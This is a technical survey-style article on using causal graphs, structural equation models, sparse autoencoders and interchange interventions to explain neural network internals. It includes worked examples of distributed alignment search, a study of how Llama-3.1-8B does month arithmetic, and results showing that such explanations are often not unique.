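# Causal graphs and latent variable models as explanations of neural network internals

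## What are features and circuits, and what would it mean to explain them causally?

Researchers use causal graphs and latent variable models to explain what happens inside artificial neural networks. Both kinds of model rest on structural equations. *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling* (Pearl, 2011) traces these equations to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and the econometricians of the 1940s, who wanted to draw causal conclusions by combining observational data with theoretical assumptions. Since then, some researchers have concentrated on diagrams of causes and effects and on what would happen if somebody intervened, while others have concentrated on estimating quantities that nobody can measure directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output, have borrowed from both approaches.

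### Layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of simple computations. In the basic kind, each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds constants called biases and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. In symbols, layer l computes

a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾),

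where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input. Training sets the weights W and the biases b, and afterwards they stay put. The *activation* of a unit, or neuron, is the number it takes on a given input. The same word covers the vector of all such numbers at one layer.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a shared vector called the residual stream. Attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, read from this vector and add their output to it. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), small feedforward networks that work on each position separately, do the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that the residual stream at any layer equals the encoded input plus the sum of everything that earlier components have added. An early component can therefore affect a much later one without acting through the layers between them.

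### Why single neurons make poor variables

Some neurons come close to representing a single concept. A neuron that represented only "blue" would be strongly active on the word "blue" and quiet elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activation would move the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that two or more unrelated concepts each make the neuron strongly active, and changing its activation alters behaviour connected with all of them.

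The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer of two neurons encodes three features. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but three can be 120 degrees apart, for instance (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The first neuron then helps encode all three features. If one feature is present at a time, a later layer can still identify it, because projecting the activation onto that feature's direction gives 1 and projecting it onto either of the others gives −½, which a ReLU sets to zero. If the first two features are present together, the projection onto each of their directions is only ½. The arrangement works well as long as features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

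Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not establish it, since Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. Another, simpler reason to distrust neurons in the residual stream is that nothing there makes the individual axes special. Inside an MLP, the nonlinearity does so by acting on each neuron separately. Rotating the residual stream's coordinates and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged, so there is no particular reason for meaning to lie along the axes.

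### Features and the sparse autoencoder

Researchers have therefore moved from neurons to features. A *feature* is a direction, subspace or learned coordinate of the activations that researchers propose as a meaningful variable. Barez and colleagues also require a feature's activation to predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. The first definition leaves causal relevance to be tested, so a direction that fails the test can still be a feature under that definition, but not under theirs.

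If a researcher already has a concept in mind, labelled examples can be enough to find a direction for it. One known direction in the residual stream, for example, steers language models towards or away from refusing a request, though this does not show that refusal has no other representation in the network. For finding features without naming them first, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on recorded activations. It has two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

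z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is an activation vector from the network under study. The vector z is longer than h, often by a factor of 2 to 16, and each of its entries is the activation of one feature. The decoder reconstructs h as ĥ. Column i of W_dec is the direction that feature i contributes, so in the second equation ĥ is a constant plus a weighted sum of feature directions.

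In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, the part of h that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second penalises the total size of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but gradient descent can't minimise that count because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Training could also lower the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of each column at 1. Other variants keep only the k largest entries of z, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

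This training objective does not include the network's output, so an SAE may find directions that summarise the recorded activations well but that no later layer uses. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) accordingly classes SAEs as a correlational method. It also notes as a drawback that learned directions, unlike neurons, come from an extra model attached to the network. Testing whether a direction affects behaviour requires a further experiment.

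### Circuits

A *circuit* is a part of a network's computation that researchers propose as the mechanism for a behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph of the computation graph, which shows everything the network calculates and in what order. The nodes are either components, such as attention heads and MLPs, or features, and the edges are the connections that carry information between them. A well-known example is a pair of attention heads in different layers that together continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, they make the network more likely to predict "B" after a new "A".

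Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of work on circuits. In one, researchers look for a minimal set of heads and layers that reproduces a capability, such as comparing two numbers, over a whole dataset. In the other, they trace how features combine to produce the answer to a single prompt. A circuit that explains the model's behavior over a dataset can still fail on individual inputs, and an explanation of one prompt may not hold for others.

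The words "produces" and "drives" are causal, and papers often use "drives" to describe what a feature does. The field has adopted the vocabulary of causal modelling to specify exactly what researchers commit to when they use such words.

### A trained network as a causal model

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables may directly affect which others. It doesn't specify how strong the effects are or what form they take. Most of the graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows because, as Pearl explains, drawing an arrow only allows for a possible influence, while omitting one rules out any direct influence.

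An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value while the rest of the system computes as usual. Take Pearl's three-variable chain, in which some trait Z of a patient affects the treatment X, and the treatment affects the response Y:

z = f_Z(u_Z),  x = f_X(z, u_X),  y = f_Y(x, u_Y)

The u's stand for everything outside the model. To represent the intervention do(X = x₀), Pearl replaces the middle equation with x = x₀ and leaves the other two alone. The patient's trait then no longer affects the treatment, just as when an experimenter assigns treatments.

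A causal graph together with a function that computes each variable from its parents, the variables with arrows into it, is a *structural causal model* (SCM). A trained network fits this definition without any forcing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a network of three layers:

H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂)

The input X is the only variable that comes from outside the model. The two hidden layers and the output are internal variables, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the layers' computations, which anyone with the weights can read off. The model is deterministic, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation.

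A toy network with one unit per layer illustrates this. Let H₁ = 2X, H₂ = max(0, H₁ − 1) and Y = 3H₂. On the input X = 2, the network computes H₁ = 4, H₂ = 3 and Y = 9. Setting H₂ to 1 lowers Y to 3 but leaves H₁ at 4, because H₁ is upstream of H₂. Someone who only recorded activations would find that Y = 3 · max(0, H₁ − 1) on every input, and might conclude that H₁ acts on Y directly. Holding H₂ at 1 while changing H₁ shows that H₁ affects Y only through H₂, because Y stays at 3.

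A "soft" intervention replaces the computation of a group of units with a simpler function instead of fixing their values. Interchange interventions, the main tool for testing causal graphs against networks, are based on copying an activation from a run on a different input.

The causal graph of a trained network is a fact about its weights, not a hypothesis as in medicine or economics. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines one variable as a parent of another if changing the first can change the value computed for the second while all other variables are held fixed. This graph is of limited use, however, because intervening on individual neurons reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream, which merely reproduces the architecture (*The Tangled Web They Weave*, 2026).

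The second difference is that a network has no hidden disturbances. Pearl gives the example of a student, Joe, who received 0.5 units of tutoring, studied for 1 unit of time and scored 1.5 on an exam. In the model, the score is 0.7 times the tutoring plus 0.4 times the study time plus an unobserved personal factor. To find what Joe would have scored with twice the study time, one first works out his personal factor from the observed values, which gives 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. Then one sets study time to 2 and recomputes the score as 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. The first step is unnecessary for a network, because the input is recorded and there is no personal factor. One more run therefore gives an exact answer to a counterfactual question about a particular run.

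An average depends on which inputs it is taken over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore defines the causal model as the network together with a distribution of inputs, such as arithmetic prompts or factual questions, that represents the behaviour under study.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) states that treating a network as a structural causal model (SCM) gives meaning to interventions on its activations but does not imply that the network has recovered real-world causes. For example, a network might diagnose pneumonia from the typeface a hospital prints on its X-rays. Its SCM would still describe the network exactly, including how the typeface leads to the diagnosis, even though typefaces do not cause pneumonia.

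### Two frameworks

Researchers in the causal graph tradition start by guessing what algorithm the network uses. They draw it as a small graph of meaningful variables, such as "the sum of the first two numbers", and state which part of the activations represents each variable. Then they intervene on the network and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Geiger and colleagues developed the most general theory of this procedure, called causal abstraction. The quality of the result depends heavily on the initial guess.

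In the latent variable tradition, researchers start with recorded data on many variables that rise and fall together. They assume that a smaller number of unmeasured variables cause this pattern, much as psychologists posit a general ability behind scores on many different tests. They write equations linking the unmeasured variables to the measured ones, estimate the coefficients and interpret them as causal effects. In a neural network, the measured variables are activations, and features are the natural candidates for the unmeasured causes. The method requires no prior guess about the network's algorithm and no access to the network beyond recorded activations.

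Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, similarly distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning that looks for the causal variables behind raw data. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers know how the network is wired and want to find the mechanism, whereas in causal representation learning the variables themselves are unknown.

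### Two meanings of "structural equation"

Both traditions use the term "structural equation", but with somewhat different meanings. In Pearl's general usage, a structural equation is a function that computes a variable from its causes, and the function can be unknown. Writing y = f_Y(x, u_Y) specifies only what Y depends on. In statistics, the equation has a definite form, usually linear, with coefficients to estimate from data, as in y = βx + u_Y. Pearl calls both kinds of model structural equation models, but it is clearer to use *structural causal model* for a graph with its functions, known or not, and *structural equation model* (SEM) for a statistical model with estimated coefficients.

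Even a linear structural equation means more than a regression equation of the same form. If x is the severity of a disease and y the severity of a symptom, then β in the structural equation is how much y would rise if x rose by one unit, whether naturally or through manipulation. A regression equation describes only how y is distributed among cases with a given x. The regression's residual is uncorrelated with x by construction, whereas u_Y in the structural equation represents real factors that may well be correlated with the disease.

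The toy network shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose a statistician records H₁ and Y and fits a straight line. If all the inputs lie between 1 and 2, the slope is exactly 3. If they all lie below ½, H₂ is always zero and so is the slope. A mixture of inputs gives a slope in between. The slope changes with the sample, even though the function f₂ stays the same.

Still, the frameworks differ in emphasis. A fitted SEM contains assumed arrows, because someone had to decide which coefficients to estimate and which to fix at zero before fitting it. Pearl therefore insists that anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept the estimates, and that the data can test only a small part of the assumptions. A researcher can also attach strengths to the arrows of a causal graph by measuring how far the output moves under each intervention. Any causal model must specify which variables exist,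 which arrows connect them and how strong the effects are, and each of these can be assumed or estimated.

| | Variables | Arrows | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own computation graph | Known: the units | Known: the wiring | Known: weights and functions |
| A small causal graph | Proposed by the researcher, though a search may locate them in the activations | Proposed, then tested by intervention | Often left open, sometimes measured by intervention |
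| An SEM fitted to activations | Number usually assumed, values inferred | Mostly assumed | Estimated from recordings |

The top row is complete, which raises the question of why anybody needs the other two.

### What a causal explanation should deliver

Most of this literature relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) holds that to explain an outcome is to show what would happen to it if the things it depends on were changed. The generalisations used must be invariant, meaning that they stay true under at least some such changes. A barometer reading predicts a storm but does not explain it, because moving the needle by hand does nothing to the weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention in this sense is any suitably external causal process,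 whether or not a person carries it out.

A causal explanation should correctly predict what would change if something were set differently. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain direction carries the sentiment of a film review and determines the rating a network predicts. The researcher should be able to use this claim to predict the network's rating when the activation along that direction is set to zero, and when it is set to the value it takes on a much angrier review. If these predictions are right only when nobody intervenes on the network, the direction may correlate with the rating without affecting it.

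By this standard alone, the complete network would be the best explanation of itself, because its weights determine the correct answer to every question of this kind. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that, in an obvious sense, researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model but lack a description that a person can understand. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) similarly argues that interventionism can show that explanations in biological or psychological terms are legitimate, but that its early formulations cannot show that they are ever better than explanations in terms of fundamental physics. Preferring a few meaningful variables to a billion weights therefore needs some further justification, and in interpretability that justification is practical. Mueller and colleagues treat the full computation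 graph as the true causal graph, then look for a smaller one because the full graph is too large to interpret.

Philosophers of science disagree about how much detail an explanation can leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes Carl Craver's view that a model with relevant details missing is only a "mechanism sketch". Craver's example is the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, which gave a role to the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane without specifying the molecules responsible. Michael Strevens holds nearly the opposite view and would remove every detail that makes no difference to whether the event occurs. An explanation of why a window broke, for example, can leave out the shape of the shards. A circuit that lists ten attention heads without specifying what each computes is a sketch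 by Craver's standard, but it could be a complete explanation by Strevens's if the question is only whether the behaviour occurs.

A smaller model has no variables for most of the interventions one could perform on the network, so anyone who claims it is correct needs to specify the range of inputs and interventions for which the claim is supposed to hold. Within that range, the claim is unusually easy to refute if it is false. Researchers can measure and change every activation in a network exactly, as Geiger and colleagues stress, whereas nobody can set the temperature of every cubic metre of air in a storm.

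## How can a causal graph be tested against a network?

Researchers already know a trained network's wiring, so they test a smaller causal graph of their own, together with an *alignment map*, a function that specifies which part of the activations stands for each variable in the graph. Without this map, the claim that a network "first adds the first two numbers" implies nothing about any particular activation, so no experiment on the network could contradict it.

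### Two graphs with the same answers

Suppose a network receives three numbers a, b and c and always outputs their sum. Here are two hypotheses about how it does this:

Graph 1: S = a + b, output = S + c

Graph 2: T = b + c, output = a + T

The graphs give the same output for every input, so checking the network's answers to more sums cannot distinguish them. They differ only in how they represent the network's intermediate computation.

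An *interchange intervention* can distinguish the two graphs. A researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces some of its activations with the values they take on a source input. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the source is (4, 5, 9), which normally gives 18. In Graph 1, S is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source, and using that value in the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. In Graph 2, T is 5 + 9 = 14 on the source, and using that value gives 1 + 14 = 15.

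The researcher then does the equivalent in the network. Suppose they suspect a group of hidden units, L, holds the intermediate sum. They record L's activations on (4, 5, 9), start the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrite L with the recorded activations and let the later layers compute the output. An output of 12 favours Graph 1, and an output of 15 favours Graph 2. If the output is still 6, the swap made no difference, and if it is 18, everything that matters about the input passes through L. The researcher doesn't need to know how L encodes the intermediate sum, because running the network on (4, 5, 9) produces the right activations. The Stanford AI Lab introduces the method with a very similar three-number adder.

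One swap can separate these two graphs, but it doesn't prove either. If L held only c, the output would be 1 + 2 + 9, which is also 12. Changing the source to (4, 6, 9) removes this coincidence, because Graph 1 then predicts 13, Graph 2 predicts 16, and copying c alone still gives 12. No number of swaps can rule out every alternative. If L holds a and b separately and a later layer adds them, copying L has the same effect as copying their sum.

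### The formal condition

Geiger and colleagues define an alignment map in two parts. The first assigns each variable of the small graph its own group of network units, with no overlap between groups, and leaves out the remaining units. The second translates each group's activations into a value of its variable. Together they give a function τ, which turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the graph, and a function ω, which turns an intervention on activations into an intervention on the graph's variables.

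Write N for the network and G for the graph. *Causal abstraction* holds if, for every input x and every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = G_ω(i)(τ(x)).

On the left side, the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right side, they translate the input and the intervention, then intervene on the graph. The two results must match. In the adder, the left side means overwriting L during the run on (1, 2, 3) and reading the output. The right side means setting S to 9 in Graph 1 while c stays at 3, which gives 12.

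Translating inputs and outputs is usually easy. For the variables in between, researchers can derive the translation from the graph. Whatever activations L takes on the input (4, 5, 9) count as "S = 9", because S is 9 on that input in Graph 1. If L takes the same activations on two inputs for which S differs, the translation fails and Graph 1 is wrong about L. The procedure also covers only activations that some input produces, which leaves out most conceivable ones, so the standard test copies activations from other runs instead of setting them to arbitrary numbers.

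Researchers can check every swap in a very small case, but for a language model they can only sample. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The graph has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable, and 531,441 combinations when both variables receive values from separate sources. The network passes all of them, as its designers intended.

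### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks seldom meet the condition perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network's output matches the graph's prediction:

IIA = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tried).

If the source always matches the base, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. IIA is more demanding when the sources differ from the base, and the Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy but imperfect IIA. A score of 1 on every variable means all the swaps had the same effect in both systems, although more than one graph can reach that score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach to testing "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the activations.

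A tiny network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrates how a correct graph can fail the test. The network computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs that are 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if O is above zero:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

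O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

The network gives the right answer on all four inputs. The hypothesized graph has two hidden variables, V₁, which carries x₁, and V₂, which carries x₂, and it outputs "true" when both are true. The obvious alignment pairs V₁ with H₁ and V₂ with H₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping V₁ makes both variables true, so the graph predicts "true". In the network, the same swap changes H₁ to 0.60 and leaves H₂ at 0.94, so O is about −0.26 and the output is "false".

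The problem is the alignment. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates Y₁ and Y₂, which are x₁ and x₂. Swapping Y₁ and rotating forward again gives H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 1.28, so O is about 0.08 and the output is "true", as predicted. In these coordinates the graph passes every swap.

The example also shows that a wrong alignment can have a high IIA. When V₁ is swapped under the faulty alignment, the network's answer differs from the graph's prediction for only one of the 16 combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 94%. The graph predicts "false" for 12 of the 16, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. An IIA therefore means little without the score of a trivial guess for comparison and enough swaps that should change the answer.

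### Learning the alignment

In a large network, nobody can guess the rotation, and the number of possible alignments is astronomical. The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds a rotation by gradient descent. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the chosen layer's activations on both.
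2. Rotate both activation vectors into new coordinates.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
4. Rotate the mixed vector back, and let the network finish its computation from there.
5. Compare the output with the graph's prediction, and adjust the rotation to bring the two closer.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. If h_base and h_source are the two activation vectors and the columns of R are the k directions to swap, all at right angles and of length 1, then the network continues from

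h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base).

The term in brackets is the difference between source and base along the k directions. Everything at right angles to those directions keeps its value from the base input. In the original method, researchers have to try different values of k. Boundless DAS, a later version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable occupies.

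On hierarchical equality, DAS found a rotation of a trained network's hidden layer with an IIA of 100%. It also reached 100% on a language task in which a model had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The graph for this task had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues could split the subspace matched to this variable into a representation of each word. The subspace stored the two words and did not yet represent the entailment relation. It still scored perfectly because copying both words also copies their relation, just as copying a and b also copies their sum. In the equality network, by contrast, the variable for "these two match" could not be split into representations of the two objects. Since both graphs had perfect scores, only the attempt to split the variables revealed this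 difference.

In DAS, the researcher still assumes the graph's variables and arrows but estimates their alignment with the network from data, much as a statistician estimates coefficients. An SAE learns directions that reconstruct recorded activations, whereas DAS learns directions that produce the predicted output when the researcher swaps the activations along them. A good score is therefore direct evidence that the directions affect behaviour. But because DAS searches for directions that fit the hypothesis, the score has to come from swaps that were not used in training. A poor score is ambiguous, because the graph may be wrong or the search may have missed the right subspace.

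Swapping can also create activations that the network never produces by itself, even though each part comes from a real input. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and so outside the disc. They measured such displacement in several common methods, including Boundless DAS. The displacement does not undermine a claim about the output if the later layers ignore the displaced directions, but it can mislead if the unusual activations switch on a normally inactive pathway that happens to produce the predicted answer.

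### How Llama works out the month

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used these tools to study how Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They also tested it on similar questions about weekdays and hours, and on plain addition problems.

The hypothesised graph has three steps. The model turns the starting month into a number K, so that August becomes 8. It then adds the offset N, which is 6 here, to get the sum S = N + K = 14. The last step converts the sum back into a month by taking the remainder after division by 12, which gives 2, or February. The divisor is 7 for weekdays and 24 for hours, and for plain addition the last step leaves the sum unchanged.

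Earlier research found that language models arrange months and weekdays in a circle within their activations, so Llama might instead move six steps around the circle from August and never represent 14. Both methods give February, but the model's mistakes hint that it computes the sum. It was right on every months question whose sum was at most 12, but on only 55% of those with a larger sum. If it were moving around a circle, going past December should be no harder than going past June.

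The researchers first used DAS to find where the model combines the month and the offset. They tested a simplified graph with only the starting concept, the offset and the answer. For example, they copied the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", and counted a success if the model answered December. They trained DAS separately for each task and layer on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on another 512. The results at layer 18, at the last position of the prompt, were as follows:

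| Task | IIA for starting concept, before the MLP | IIA for offset, before the MLP | IIA for answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points after the MLP at layer 18, which suggests that this MLP uses up the two inputs and produces the result. The low scores in the bottom row are a partial failure of the graph, because in plain addition DAS could not cleanly separate the two numbers at this point.

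These scores deserve some caution. For months, R has eight directions with 4,096 entries each, so DAS had about 33,000 numbers to adjust. The researchers used only prompts that the model answers correctly, which leaves about 70 for weekdays. The test pairs were new, but the individual prompts had almost certainly appeared in training. More importantly, testing the simplified graph cannot distinguish addition from the circle, because both include the variable "the answer is February".

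Swapping activations between tasks can distinguish the two accounts. Feucht and colleagues took the activations from "six months after August" and copied them into an unrelated addition prompt, within the subspaces that DAS had found for the two tasks' answers. The model should then output 14 if it had computed a sum for the months question, but not if it had only moved around a circle of months, because there would be no 14 to copy. It output the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers like 114 in place of 14, and never output a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Even when the activations came from months questions that the model had answered wrongly, the swap still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

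The reverse swap also worked. Copying from "6+8=" into a months question should produce February, and at layer 18 the success rate was close to the model's ordinary accuracy on months. It was at least 40% for all three cyclic tasks. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the researchers had fitted each subspace within a single task, and nothing in the training rewarded it for working in a different one.

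The researchers then examined how the model represents the sum. It encodes a number as positions on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle of period 10, 4, 14 and 24 share a position. These periods suit decimal arithmetic, not the 12-month year. The researchers located the circles using only addition prompts, then moved the activations around those circles while the model answered questions about months. Changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and on average such changes had the intended effect. However, the researchers had to move the activations to ten times their usual distance from the centre, and the method largely failed for some prompts.

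They identified 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, that write to the subspace for the sum. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition, and from 81% to 37% on months questions with offsets up to 12. Zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86% on addition and 78% on the months questions.

The evidence for weekdays is weaker. The swaps between weekdays and addition made sense only if Monday counts as 5, a correction the researchers made after seeing the results. When they moved activations around the circles, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The 28 neurons clearly matter for weekdays, but the alignment map for this task is partly a guess made to fit the data. The researchers also did not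 investigate how the model converts 14 into February, so the last arrow of the graph remains largely unexplained. They tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards.

### What the arrows leave out

The graphs so far made exact predictions because they included functions, such as S = a + b. The arrows alone would predict much less, because they don't specify how strong each effect is or whether two effects on the same variable add up or depend on each other. In the adder, changing S always changes the output, but in the "and" network, changing V₁ changes the output only if V₂ is true.

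Even a graph with functions can pass every swap and still omit a good deal. In the rotated coordinates of the "and" network,

O = 1.28Y₁ + 0.60Y₂ − 1.8.

Y₁ has more than twice the weight of Y₂, although the graph treats them alike. If Y₂ is 1, the answer changes from "false" to "true" when Y₁ passes about 0.94, so a value of 0.9 still counts as false. An IIA of 100% doesn't show any of this, because the graph's variables can only be true or false and interchange interventions only copy 0 or 1.

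Researchers can recover some of the missing detail by measuring how far a swap moves the probability of the predicted answer, instead of counting matching answers. This distinguishes a weak effect from none. Swapping two variables at once, each from a different source, can expose interactions between them. The general theory of Geiger and colleagues lets researchers choose how to compare the two systems' states, which interventions to sample and how to summarise the results. An average suits a claim about typical behaviour, while a safety claim may call for the worst case. Whatever they choose, finding out how the network behaves between the tested values requires interventions at those intermediate values.

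A single score also hides the pattern of the failures. In the months experiment, counting only exact matches would have treated 114 like any other wrong number. The full range of outputs showed that these errors were exactly 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds digit for months, so the copied activations leave that digit undetermined.

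## Do interventions single out one graph?

More than one graph can pass every swap, as in the adder, and researchers usually test only the few graphs they have thought of. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions rule out all but one answer. For a trained network, the question is whether the standard tests rule out all but one explanation of a behaviour.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

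Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model's behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* therefore trains networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they took every subgraph connecting the inputs to the output, deleted the rest of the network, and kept the subgraphs that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that could describe each remaining neuron. In the algorithm-first search, they wrote XOR as a combination of simpler gates and used interchange interventions to test which groups of neurons could hold each gate. Neither search gave a unique answer:

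| What might be unique | What the searches found in one XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits compute XOR perfectly |
| The interpretation of a given circuit | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the algorithms tested reach an IIA of 100% |
| The algorithm's location | 159 perfect placements across the two algorithms |

In another XOR network, the researchers tested all 56 ways of writing XOR with "and", "or" and "not" in at most three steps. Four of these formulas fitted the network perfectly, in 12 placements altogether.

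Some of these explanations are less different than the totals suggest. Two of the four formulas are:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

Two of the four formulas use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as "true", so a neuron for "A or B" in one formula is a neuron for "neither A nor B" in the other. The remaining two formulas are also relabellings of each other. Counting each pair once leaves two algorithms. One can be placed in the network in two ways and the other in four, so the explanation is still not unique.

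Other explanations differ only in situations that never arise. In one circuit, neuron U is true when the two inputs are equal, and neuron V is true unless both inputs are true. The output neuron could be computing "not U" or "V and not U". These give the same output for every input, because whenever U is false the inputs differ, which makes V true. An intervention that made U and V both false could distinguish them, but no input produces that combination.

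Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit-first totals are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that contained more than 70% of the network's components.

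Training had mixed effects on the number of explanations. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, but the decline levelled off at about four gates. Training to a very low error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of placements for each. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,270 to 16,400. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

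The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This shows that the problem can occur with more realistic data, but it gives little evidence about whether it occurs in wide layers, because the layers they searched had at most three neurons each.

### When the alignment map does the work

DAS can only rotate activations before swapping coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, on every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

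- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer is *input-injective*, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same activations there.
- Every layer is *output-surjective*, meaning that for each possible answer, some activations at that layer make the later layers give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
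- The network solves the task.

Applied to the adder, the proof assigns each input's activations a unique code number, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. The map puts this code in both the coordinate for S and a spare coordinate. If (1, 2, 3) has the code 17 and (4, 5, 9) has the code 42, the first input becomes the pair (17, 17) and the second becomes (42, 42). Since 42 identifies the input, it determines that S = 9, so the first coordinate qualifies as a representation of S.

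Copying S from the second input into the first gives (42, 17). No input produces this pair, so the person constructing the map can choose which activations it translates back into. Graph 1 predicts 12, so they choose activations that make the later layers output 12. Such activations must exist because the layer is output-surjective. To match Graph 2 instead, they let the first coordinate stand for T and choose activations that lead to 15. Doing this for every possible pair gives a perfect IIA for either graph. The map is then a lookup table of the graph's predictions, and the network need not compute S or T.

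The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers whose weights are exact real numbers are almost certainly input-injective before training. Output-surjectivity can fail when a language model's last layer has too few dimensions for its vocabulary, but earlier work suggests this rarely matters in practice. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it by training on a limited number of swaps.

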